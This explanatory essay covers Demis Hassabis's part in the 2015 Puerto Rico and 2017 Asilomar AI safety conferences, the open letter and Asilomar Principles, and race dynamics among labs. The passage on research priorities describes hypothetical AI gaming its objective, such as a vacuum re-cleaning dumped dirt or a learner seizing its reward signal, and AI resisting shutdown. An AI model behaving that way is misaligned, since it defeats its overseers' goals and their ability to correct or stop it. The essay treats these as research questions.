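# Demis Hassabis at the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI safety conferences

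## The two conferences and Hassabis's part in them

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind and still heads it. He took part in two invitation-only conferences on AI safety, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015 and at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast in January 2017. Both were organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014. Hassabis helped to organise the first conference and signed the resulting open letter. At the second, he sat on a panel about superintelligence with Elon Musk and signed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 non-binding guidelines for AI research and use. Most of these facts are easy to establish, but how much they reveal about his view of the dangers of AI is harder to settle, partly because the organisers kept the first meeting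 confidential.

According to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who programmed the best-selling game Theme Park at 17, studied computer science at Cambridge, founded a games studio and then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for about $650 million according to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). At the time of the first conference, Hassabis was a vice president of engineering at Google DeepMind and led Google's work on general AI.

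The organisers gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its aftermath separate sessions, and Hassabis did not appear in both sessions at both conferences, so it helps to distinguish three terms. AGI, which the organisers also called "human-level AI", is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence. If an AI system could improve its own design, it would become better at making further improvements, and its abilities might rise very fast. Someone can believe in AGI without believing in an intelligence explosion, for instance if they expect each further step to be slow and expensive.

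Before 2015, the people who built AI and the people who worried about where it might lead seldom met. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, traces the split to the "AI winters", periods when confidence in the field collapsed. Researchers gave up on building a whole mind and worked on separate abilities such as vision or speech, so the consequences of success seemed remote. Outsiders took up the question instead, many of them transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond their biological limits. Bostrom began writing about superintelligence for that audience in the 1990s.

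Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who was elected president of the main professional association of AI researchers in 2007, had tried to get the field to take up the subject at an earlier meeting, also at Asilomar. Most of the researchers there doubted the intelligence explosion and thought near-term problems deserved their attention more. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped to run the panel on long-term questions, recalled that people found the idea academically interesting but did not think it was going to happen. From about 2010, deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to break records in image and speech recognition. Opinion had softened by the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, but Tegmark still could not assume that the discussion would be civil. He told The New Yorker that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks.

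Hassabis was a builder, but he knew people on the other side. He had visited Tegmark at MIT about two years before Tegmark visited DeepMind's offices in January 2014, and he had met Musk at a conference in 2012. *The control key* (2023), a magazine article from Readly, recounts a conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk explains that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list of threats. The article appeared eleven years after the conversation, when talk of AI risk had become common, so it is less reliable than a note from 2012 would be. If the story is accurate, Hassabis was worried about AI before FLI existed, so he cannot have got that worry from the conferences.

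### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers' own record, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Four of them worked for Google: Peter Norvig, its director of research, and the three founders of DeepMind, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Horvitz and Selman were also members, so the committee included both veterans of the sceptical Asilomar meeting and the heads of the company most openly trying to build AGI.

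Hassabis's role on the committee is unclear because the published record does not show which member did what. Members of a scientific committee may choose the speakers and shape the sessions, or they may do little more than lend their names to the invitation. A separate group of local organisers also worked on the event. Tegmark recalls telephoning many AI researchers himself to get enough of them to attract the rest, and he credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a group of young volunteers with drafting the list of research priorities for the meeting to discuss.

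According to the programme, Hassabis spoke on the morning of Sunday 4 January in the session "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", with Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers limited that session to whether, when and by what route human-level AI would come. They left questions about what would happen next, whether machines would have goals, and ethics until four in the afternoon. The speakers in the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who paid for much of the conference. Legg was one of the panelists.

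Hassabis very probably did not sit on the afternoon panel. The programme does not list him for that session, but it names only some of the panelists, introducing them with the word "include". Tegmark, who moderated, later named the eight people who were on stage at the end. Hassabis was not among them, though Richard Mallah of FLI, whom the programme also does not list for that session, was.

Legg was the obvious founder to send because he had written his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Hassabis had also already spoken in the morning, which gave him less claim on a place in the afternoon. The division therefore shouldn't be read as reluctance, but it does mean that the one talk Hassabis gave in 2015 was, by design, about building AGI and not about its dangers.

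Even that talk is not public. The organisers admitted no journalists and applied what they called Chatham House Rules. The usual Chatham House Rule lets people use what they hear at a meeting if they do not attribute it to a speaker, but FLI's stricter version barred them from sharing anyone's talks or statements without permission. Tegmark traces the ban on journalists to an event at MIT in the autumn of 2014, when Musk spoke about space exploration for an hour and answered one question about AI with a remark about "summoning the demon". Most of the press reported only that remark. Tegmark wanted researchers with opposing views to find common ground, and he thought reporters had every incentive to look for quarrels.

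FLI's page links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks in the programme, including those by the two men who shared Hassabis's session. It has none for Hassabis, Musk or two of the lawyers. Hassabis may have withheld permission, spoken without slides, or shown unpublished work that Google wanted to keep private, so the missing slides don't indicate what his talk covered.

The nearest substitute is a short essay from the same year, *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). The three wrote it for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. The three wrote that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that the safety and ethics of AI deserved serious thought. They also complained of two kinds of exaggeration. Some people had begun to predict that human-level AI was just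 around the corner, which the three flatly denied, and doomsday images from Hollywood had spread into the news.

Their own forecast was that the remaining technical problems could be overcome but would take "a generation of talented researchers", with plentiful computing power and ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. They concluded that the wait would give the field time to come to grips with the "many subtle safety and ethical questions". That reassurance depends on the timetable, and the same concern for safety would have called for a much more urgent essay if they had expected AGI within a few years.

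The essay is good evidence of what DeepMind's founders were willing to say publicly in 2015, and it touches on the question of Hassabis's session, "how and when". But it cannot substitute for his talk. Three people signed it, and no one can tell which sentences are his. It is a few paragraphs for general readers, with no technical argument and no mention of superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. The purpose of the rules in Puerto Rico was also to let people say things in the room that they would not put on a website. Hassabis may have repeated the essay's forecast there, or given a shorter timeline.

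### Musk's donation and the grants

The meeting ended with wide agreement that safety research was worth doing, which the open letter and a document of research priorities recorded. At the close of the intelligence explosion session, Musk announced a large gift to FLI for research on AI safety. He did not name the sum because his company SpaceX was days from a rocket launch and did not want competing headlines, and Tegmark invoked the confidentiality rule to keep the news private. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that had helped with the conference, gave the figure as $10 million in its public notice of 15 January, CSER (2015).

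FLI's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) says Musk decided to fund the programme after seeing so many leading researchers sign the open letter, including Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders. Musk himself gave the researchers' agreement as his reason. Yet Tegmark dates the commitment to 27 December 2014, a week before the conference. Musk first objected by phone that a safety programme might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers press on while paying lip service to safety. After the call he emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, and in the next line suggested $10 million. If Tegmark's dates are right, the signatures, including Hassabis's, did not cause Musk's decision, though they may have confirmed it or given him a good public explanation for it.

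FLI then invited proposals, and about 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). Reviewers asked about a quarter of them for full proposals. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. About $6 million of this came from Musk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the remaining $1,186,000 because it thought too many good proposals would otherwise be rejected.

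Three project teams were to work on systems that learn people's preferences by watching what they do, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was to work on systems that explain their decisions. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" and $1.5 million for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

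Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choice of winners for this first sizeable AI safety fund, but acknowledged that the research might not prove useful. It also noted that deep learning, the technique behind the systems Hassabis was building at DeepMind, was somewhat under-represented, and suspected that small budgets had deterred some strong applicants from leading institutions.

### Asilomar, January 2017

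The second conference ran from the evening of 5 January to 8 January 2017, after a workshop where the grant winners reported on their progress. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a scientific committee of seven, all of whom had served in 2015 and none of whom was a founder of DeepMind.

Hassabis had more to do on stage at Asilomar. On the morning of Saturday 7 January, he gave one of three talks on creating human-level AI, alongside Ray Kurzweil of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook, and then joined a panel of eight on the same subject. In the afternoon, he sat on a panel of nine called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" with Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Kurzweil, Selman, Tallinn, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. They discussed what would probably happen if people succeeded in building AGI, and what they would like to happen. The organisers had kept this subject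 out of his session two years earlier.

The rules had also loosened. Participants were under what FLI called a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, and FLI published recordings only with each speaker's approval. According to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, the policy still discouraged reports of who had said what. But FLI posted video of Hassabis's talk and both his panels, so his own words are available for 2017. This time Legg's talk on superintelligence has neither slides nor video. The approval rule limited what was published, and a speaker who expects publication may be careful. Hassabis was also speaking at a meeting attended by Larry Page, the co-founder of DeepMind's parent company.

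The videos and two published accounts establish that Hassabis attended the meeting, although FLI's page omits him from both the caption to the group photograph and the list of people "not in photo". Tegmark prints the same photograph and lists Hassabis among those who "arrived later". Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, also puts him at the meeting.

### Attendance, membership and belief

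Being at Asilomar proves little about what anyone believed. LeCun and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, were both on the morning panel with Hassabis. LeCun had been at a dinner in November 2014 where, Metz reports, the Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that his fears were mistaken. A year after Asilomar, Etzioni told another audience that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". According to Metz, Hassabis still thought Musk's views extreme in 2018.

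The harmony of the meetings also can't count for much, because FLI wanted consensus and planned for it. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that Asilomar had done a great job of making everyone aware that they all agreed on the value of safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

Serving on the 2015 committee is better evidence, because it put Hassabis's reputation at some risk. AI safety was still slightly disreputable among AI researchers. A speaker at Asilomar described a postdoc who had studied it in secret for fear of his professor, and later found that the professor was doing the same. Hassabis put his name to a meeting with an entire session on the intelligence explosion, a topic many of his peers would have thought beneath them, so he at least considered it fit for serious scientific discussion. All three DeepMind founders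 joined the committee, which suggests a company decision as much as a personal conviction, and a company has other reasons to help run such a meeting. It can influence the research agenda, meet potential hires, and reassure people who might otherwise want to regulate it. Membership is equally consistent with all of these motives, and it does not show how probable Hassabis thought a disaster was or what he would have given up to avoid one.

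The absence of DeepMind's founders from the 2017 committee supports even less. It is not good evidence that DeepMind was retreating, because the company was well represented at the conference that year. Legg gave a talk, Suleyman sat on a panel about automation and work, and Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI founder and a local organiser of the conference, was working at DeepMind.

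## The open letter and the principles he signed

Hassabis's talk in Puerto Rico remains private, but both texts he signed are public in full.

### The 2015 letter

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, is four paragraphs long. It begins with the steady progress of AI and the hope that it might help to end disease and poverty. The signatories then make a single recommendation, for "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial". The document attached to the letter defines "beneficial" as good for society and "robust" as meaning that the benefits are guaranteed.

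The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and they proposed no regulation or limit on what a company might build. They referred to "potential pitfalls" but did not describe any way AI might do harm, and they did not mention superintelligence.

The letter was mild enough to attract people who agreed on little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which by 2015 was working on the dangers of superintelligence, signed it. So did LeCun and Etzioni, who thought such fears overblown, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA. It was also easy for Hassabis to sign as the head of an AI company, since it called for more research, some of which his own staff could do. His signature therefore shows that he thought safety research worth doing, but it is weak evidence of how worried he was.

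The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the letter's full text on 11 January, so the date now on FLI's web page, 28 October 2015, is misleading. Just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind. The signature count on FLI's page has since reached 11,251.

### The research priorities

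The attached document, which has the same title as the letter, is much more specific. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted it. The 23 January 2015 version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* divides the research into short-term and long-term questions.

Some of the short-term questions are for economists and lawyers, such as when and in what order machines will take over various jobs, what will happen to wages, and who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

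"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" sorts the other short-term questions, which are for computer scientists, by what can go wrong. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Engineers had already done this for the kernel of an operating system, but a kernel runs on a machine whose behaviour they know in advance. A robot works in surroundings that its designers only partly understand, and it may keep learning as it works, so it is unclear how much anyone can prove about it.

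Validity concerns the specification itself. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can behave badly, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ does not capture what people wanted. Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, when they should have specified a clean floor. The robot can meet the requirement by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

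Security means keeping intruders from manipulating a system, and one question is how far machine learning can help detect them. Control is about what people can do once a system is running. One example is the question of how a self-driving car should hand the wheel back to its driver.

The long-term questions are about systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that the probability of such systems is not negligible, without claiming that they are likely, and points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. It compares the research to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even if the house will probably never burn down. Hassabis, who thought AGI would take a generation, could accept this argument alongside a colleague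 who thought it would take a century.

The same four headings return, with harder problems:

- Verification: how could anyone check a system that rewrites itself? Its designers would want a proof that each new version is trustworthy. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system above a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot in any straightforward way vouch for a successor that reasons as it does.
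- Validity: how could a system learn what people value, given that nobody can write it all down? One candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers people's preferences from their behaviour.
- Security: if nobody has solved the problems of validity and control, could engineers build a secure container for a system that might do harm outside it?
- Control: could a system be "corrigible", meaning that it would not resist being switched off or altered? The difficulty is that a system choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish the task once it is off.

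"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also warns, in its section on validity, about ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A sufficiently capable system might seize control of the signal instead of doing the task. The warning applied to Hassabis's own work, since DeepMind had made its name by using reinforcement learning to train programs to play Atari video games.

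The document ends its long-term section with the intelligence explosion, which it treats as a subject for study. It quotes the panel chaired by Horvitz and Selman, whose members were sceptical but thought more research would be valuable. The dangers missing from the letter are therefore all in the attachment, phrased as research questions, though someone could sign the letter without reading that far.

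### What Hassabis contributed

Hassabis did read it. A note on the first page of the January version thanks 17 people by name for "valuable feedback", and he is the only one from DeepMind. The note does not specify what each person suggested, so his comments may have been extensive or trivial. Still, his signature means more than that of someone who came across the letter online.

Hassabis is also listed as an author of the open letter, which shows that he was among its most prominent backers but is poor evidence that he wrote any of it. The journal AI Magazine printed the letter at the end of 2015, and its citation for Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*, lists ten authors, with Hassabis sixth. These are the first ten names on FLI's list of prominent signatories, in the same order, which suggests that someone copied the top of that list. Most of the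 letter's wording also appears in the opening of the document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted.

The same issue carried a revised version of the priorities document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which again thanks Hassabis. By then the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had also added a reply to critics who called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". Being associated with the subject, even in so cautious a form, evidently still carried some reputational risk.

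### How the Asilomar Principles were made

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed the Asilomar AI Principles. Before the conference, they read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how people should manage it. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the invitees, who proposed changes and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.

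At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and suggested further changes. They produced some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) arranges them in three groups. Numbers 1 to 5 cover research, including its goals, its funding and relations between researchers and governments. Numbers 6 to 18 cover ethics and values, such as safety, privacy, shared prosperity and human control. Numbers 19 to 23 cover longer-term issues. Six of the principles bear most directly on the dangers of advanced AI:

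- Principle 5, Race Avoidance: teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".
- Principle 18, AI Arms Race: there should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision.
- Principle 19, Capability Caution: because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
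- Principle 21, Risks: planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the expected impact of the risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". An existential risk is one that threatens the survival or the whole future of humanity.
- Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement: "strict safety and control measures" must apply to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in their quality or number.
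- Principle 23, Common Good: people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

Under the 90 per cent threshold, all 23 principles could pass even if every voter rejected at least two of them. With 100 voters, for example, ten could reject any given principle and it would still pass. They need not be the same ten each time, so there could be as many as 230 rejections across the 23 principles, or more than two per voter.

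That case is unlikely, but it shows why Hassabis's attendance is not evidence that he supported any particular principle. FLI's account of the process doesn't list individual votes either. His signature is much better evidence, because he could only sign the principles as a whole.

The Future of Life Institute, which collected the signatures, lists Hassabis first among the signatories in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), ahead of Yoshua Bengio and Musk. The current web page for the Principles is dated 11 August 2017, but more than 1,500 people had already signed them by 31 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

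Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he was "a little bit torn" about signing the principles. He disliked the wording of many of them and thought that some mattered far more than others, but he signed because he agreed with their spirit. Hassabis may have had similar doubts about one or more of the principles, but his signature shows that he was willing to have people cite the whole list with his name on it.

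### From research to conduct

Hassabis agreed to considerably more in 2017 than in 2015. The letter recommended research, which other people could do while DeepMind went on as before, but several of the Principles are about how developers themselves should behave. The Principles also name catastrophic and existential risk, self-improving AI, and competition that might lead developers to neglect safety, whereas the letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls".

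Some of the principles applied to Hassabis far more than to most signatories. Unlike the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who also signed, he ran a team developing AI, and under Principle 5 such teams should cooperate with their rivals to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 23, under which superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one organisation, was also awkward for him because a very large company owned his laboratory. The company could still argue that its work would benefit everyone.

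The wording is firmest in the long-term group. Nearly all of the principles use "should", and only three use "must", one on privacy and two in this group, on catastrophic risk and self-improvement. Principle 22, on self-improvement, is the closest that either text comes to a limit on AI development, but it does not ban self-improving systems. A developer could build one and comply if its safety measures were "strict", a word the Principles do not define.

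### Objections and replies

Signatories as well as outsiders complained that the Principles were vague. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed because he thought FLI had usefully combined several earlier sets of principles. But in an interview with FLI (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*), he worried about the word "commensurate" in Principle 21, which ties effort to expected impact. People usually calculate expected impact by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss. Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of one in a hundred million.

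Principle 21 ties the effort spent on a risk to its expected impact. Suppose AI has a one-in-100-million chance of causing human extinction. If we count only the 7.5 billion or so people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives, and the principle would require very little. If we also count ten million billion future lives that extinction would prevent, to take an illustrative figure, the expected loss rises to about 100 million lives, and the principle would require an enormous effort. Two people could sign Principle 21 and disagree completely about what to do, so Hassabis's signature does not reveal how much effort he thought the risk deserved.

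Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, thought some vagueness was useful at such an early stage. He told the technology site Gizmodo in early 2017 that FLI hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as make them stronger and faster. This is a reasonable defence of a document meant to start a discussion, but it is less convincing for one meant to hold anyone to a promise, because a developer who can choose what the promise means can hardly break it.

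Weld agreed with Principle 19 as written because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from unemployment and from terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the opposite view. He told the Future of Life Institute that people in cryptography prepare for the worst case by default, and that AI safety researchers should likewise assume AI will become as capable as possible. He argued that they would lose little if this assumption proved wrong.

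Yampolskiy's reply is weaker than it looks, because money and attention spent on superintelligence can't go to the problems Weld raised. But Weld was objecting to an implication, and signing a text doesn't mean endorsing everything it implies. Principle 19 contains no forecast, so Hassabis could sign it and still believe, as he had written in 2015, that AGI was a generation away.

Bill Hibbard, one of the researchers thanked alongside Hassabis in the 2015 document, thought the Principles were too weak on transparency. Principle 7 is about explaining harm an AI system has caused, and Principle 8 its part in judicial decisions. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, called these two "much too narrow". He argued that advanced AI would do many things too complex and subtle for people to notice, so developers should be open about what such systems are for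 and how they work.

The most obvious weakness of the Principles was the lack of enforcement. Gizmodo pointed out that developers could ignore them without consequences and that there was no procedure for updating them. The Future of Life Institute itself called them "aspirational goals" in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Lin argued that norms can work without legal penalties, citing the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had never signed but, he said, obeyed. That example is weaker now, since the United States agreed in 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine. Lin was more guarded in his later interview with Conn, saying that norms were "much better than nothing" but would make a poor main line of defence.

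Weld found a related problem in Principle 18, on autonomous weapons. An arms race needs at least two parties, and each can claim that it is only responding to the other. The principle does not specify who must do what, so no particular party can violate it.

Another objection is about who got to vote. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compare the meeting with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research. They argue that the earlier conference helped scientists avoid stricter regulation, and that FLI copied its main defect by letting the people who stood to profit from a technology set the terms of debate about it. Participants at a follow-up meeting 25 years after the 1975 conference concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had grown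 so strong.

Aguirre answered that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to involve many kinds of people but also to rely on developers' knowledge of what they were building. FLI had invited economists, lawyers and philosophers too, and it later opened online forums where anyone could disagree politely with the Principles. It also recorded a podcast with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe, two academics who study the governance of new technology, about how the public might get a say. But all of this discussion came after the vote, and FLI did not change the text. Blue and Hogan are right that a 90 per cent majority of invited guests does not represent the public. The vote still shows what the guests thought, and the objection does not make Hassabis's own signature any less genuine.

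### California's endorsement

The California Legislature also endorsed the Principles in a 2018 resolution. Assembly member Kevin Kiley led the effort to pass it. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The resolution created no duties for developers and ordered only that the Assembly's chief clerk send out copies.

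The Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a nearly identical resolution in August 2023. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) shows that it went to a Senate committee later that month and lists no Senate vote. The resolution's text, in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gives the number of signatories as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

The Senate's vote in 2018 was unanimous too, which suggests that endorsing the Principles carried no political risk. Supporters could also interpret them quite differently. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the vote, Jessica Cussins, who led its AI policy work, called for norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". Kiley, in the same announcement, said the endorsement would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI.

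## What he said at Asilomar

FLI's videos cover Hassabis's talk and both his panels, but the people who wrote about his remarks concentrated on the afternoon panel, on superintelligence.

### The morning session

The organisers had added a question about safety to the session on human-level AI since 2015. According to Conn, it asked how to make future systems more robust, so that they "do what we want without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked". After the talks, Hassabis sat on a panel with researchers from Facebook, IBM and Apple, some of the companies that would have to cooperate to avoid a race between developers.

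Slate Star Codex describes some of what DeepMind's staff discussed at the conference, without naming speakers. By its account, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had become much stronger, and its makers were trying to understand what optimal play would be. It won with moves that human masters had dismissed centuries earlier, and DeepMind's programmers needed help from a Go master, employed by the company, to understand its decisions. Some of this may come from Hassabis's talk, but several of his colleagues were also there, and it has little bearing on how dangerous he thought AI was.

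### Whether superintelligence would come, and how soon

In the afternoon Tegmark questioned a panel of nine: Hassabis, Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Kurzweil, Selman, Tallinn, Chalmers and Harris. According to Pepping's *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE* (2017), they began with about three minutes of quick questions, then discussed the timescale, how to slow the transition down, risks and what to do about them, and finally the benefits. With so many speakers, nobody could develop an argument at length. Chalmers, on the *video* page of his website, calls the panel "very crowded" and says that despite the cast "it didn't really work".

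Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence was possible. All nine thought so, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. He then asked whether it would happen. Musk made a joke, Bostrom said "probably", and the others, including Hassabis, said yes without hesitation. Harris added that only a catastrophe or another world-changing event could prevent it.

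Hassabis's second "yes" went further than anything in his 2015 essay with Legg and Suleyman, which did not mention superintelligence. But he gave no date, and someone who expects superintelligence may still expect it to go well.

The next question was how long superintelligence would take to arrive after human-level AI. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) reports that every panelist except Musk expected it to take years. The Marketing AI Institute says that several panelists expected years and "others" expected days. Neither account lists the individual answers, but if 33rd Square is right, Hassabis said years.

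This answer of "years" refers to the time between AGI and superintelligence, so it implies nothing about when AGI itself would arrive. *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, from the Trustless Computing Association, a group that favours international oversight of AI, reports that all the panelists thought superintelligence might be "just years or a decade away", which makes the interval sound like a forecast starting in 2017.

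Tegmark thought the time AI took to go from human level to superintelligence made a huge difference. In a "hard takeoff", people have almost no time to respond, whereas a "soft takeoff" leaves them time to test systems and correct mistakes. Musk expected a hard takeoff. He said that once an AI was as smart as the most inventive human, it might be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity combined.

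Selman expected AI to pass human ability in some areas well before others. Kurzweil predicted that people would argue for a long time about whether AGI had arrived, then realise that it had been around for a few years. If either was right, developers who had promised to stop at human level and test their systems might not agree on when they had reached it.

According to Big Think, Harris said that people who find it consoling that AI is 50 or 100 years away are assuming they know how long it will take to build it safely. His point applied directly to the 2015 essay, in which Hassabis and his co-authors took the same comfort from AI being a generation away. The essay did not estimate how long the safety work would take, so they could not know that a generation was enough.

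### The coordination problem

Hassabis's most substantial remarks were about what to do. The written versions are informal and differ slightly, so the quotations from him here are approximate. The Trustless Computing Association has the fullest version, but it misspells the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's name as "Eric Rinolson", so its exact wording may not be reliable.

When asked for a core challenge to tackle now, Hassabis named "the coordination problem", in which every party would gain if all held back, but none has a reason to hold back alone. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. He said they would do so because safety work does not make a system more capable and may even "hold it back a bit". He expected this to be a big global issue, and a hard one once national governments were involved.

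He also believed people had not thought enough about governance: how many advanced AI systems there should be, how they should enter the world, and "who will set their goals".

He also suggested a remedy, saying it would be "a good thing" if the most capable developers agreed on safety procedures, or agreed that they needed to verify their systems even if that took three years. He did not specify who would do the checking, what tests a system would have to pass, or what would happen to a developer that refused. He made the suggestion in conversation, but it was notable because he would have to wait too. He returned to the idea in 2026, when, according to Semafor, he proposed that leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light.

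Political scientists and lawyers at the conference shared Hassabis's worry about a race, according to Slate Star Codex. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to get there gains a great deal, both will probably skip the safety tests. The participants saw a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. But most were American or European, and they realised they lacked good contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

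The remark therefore does little to show that Hassabis's view was original, but it is good evidence that he accepted an argument that applied to his own company. The remark also suited DeepMind in one respect, because as one of the strongest laboratories it would have helped write any rules that "the most capable" developers agreed on.

### Why two laboratories might both rush

Suppose laboratories A and B are equally close to finishing AGI. Each can wait three years to verify its system or rush to release it. On an invented scale, if the first system released works, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20, because the loser still shares in the new medicines and wealth. If there is a disaster, both get 0. A verified system is safe, but an unverified one has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

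If both wait, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60. If A rushes while B waits, A is certain to be first and has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. A can then expect 70 and B only 14. If both rush, they again have even chances of being first, but 30 per cent of the time nobody gets anything, so each can expect 42. In the table, A's result comes first:

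| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| **A rushes** | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

A does better by rushing, whether it expects B to wait (70 against 60) or to rush (42 against 14). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 42, although each would have got 60 if both had waited. This can happen even if neither is reckless or indifferent to the danger.

### When cooperation can hold

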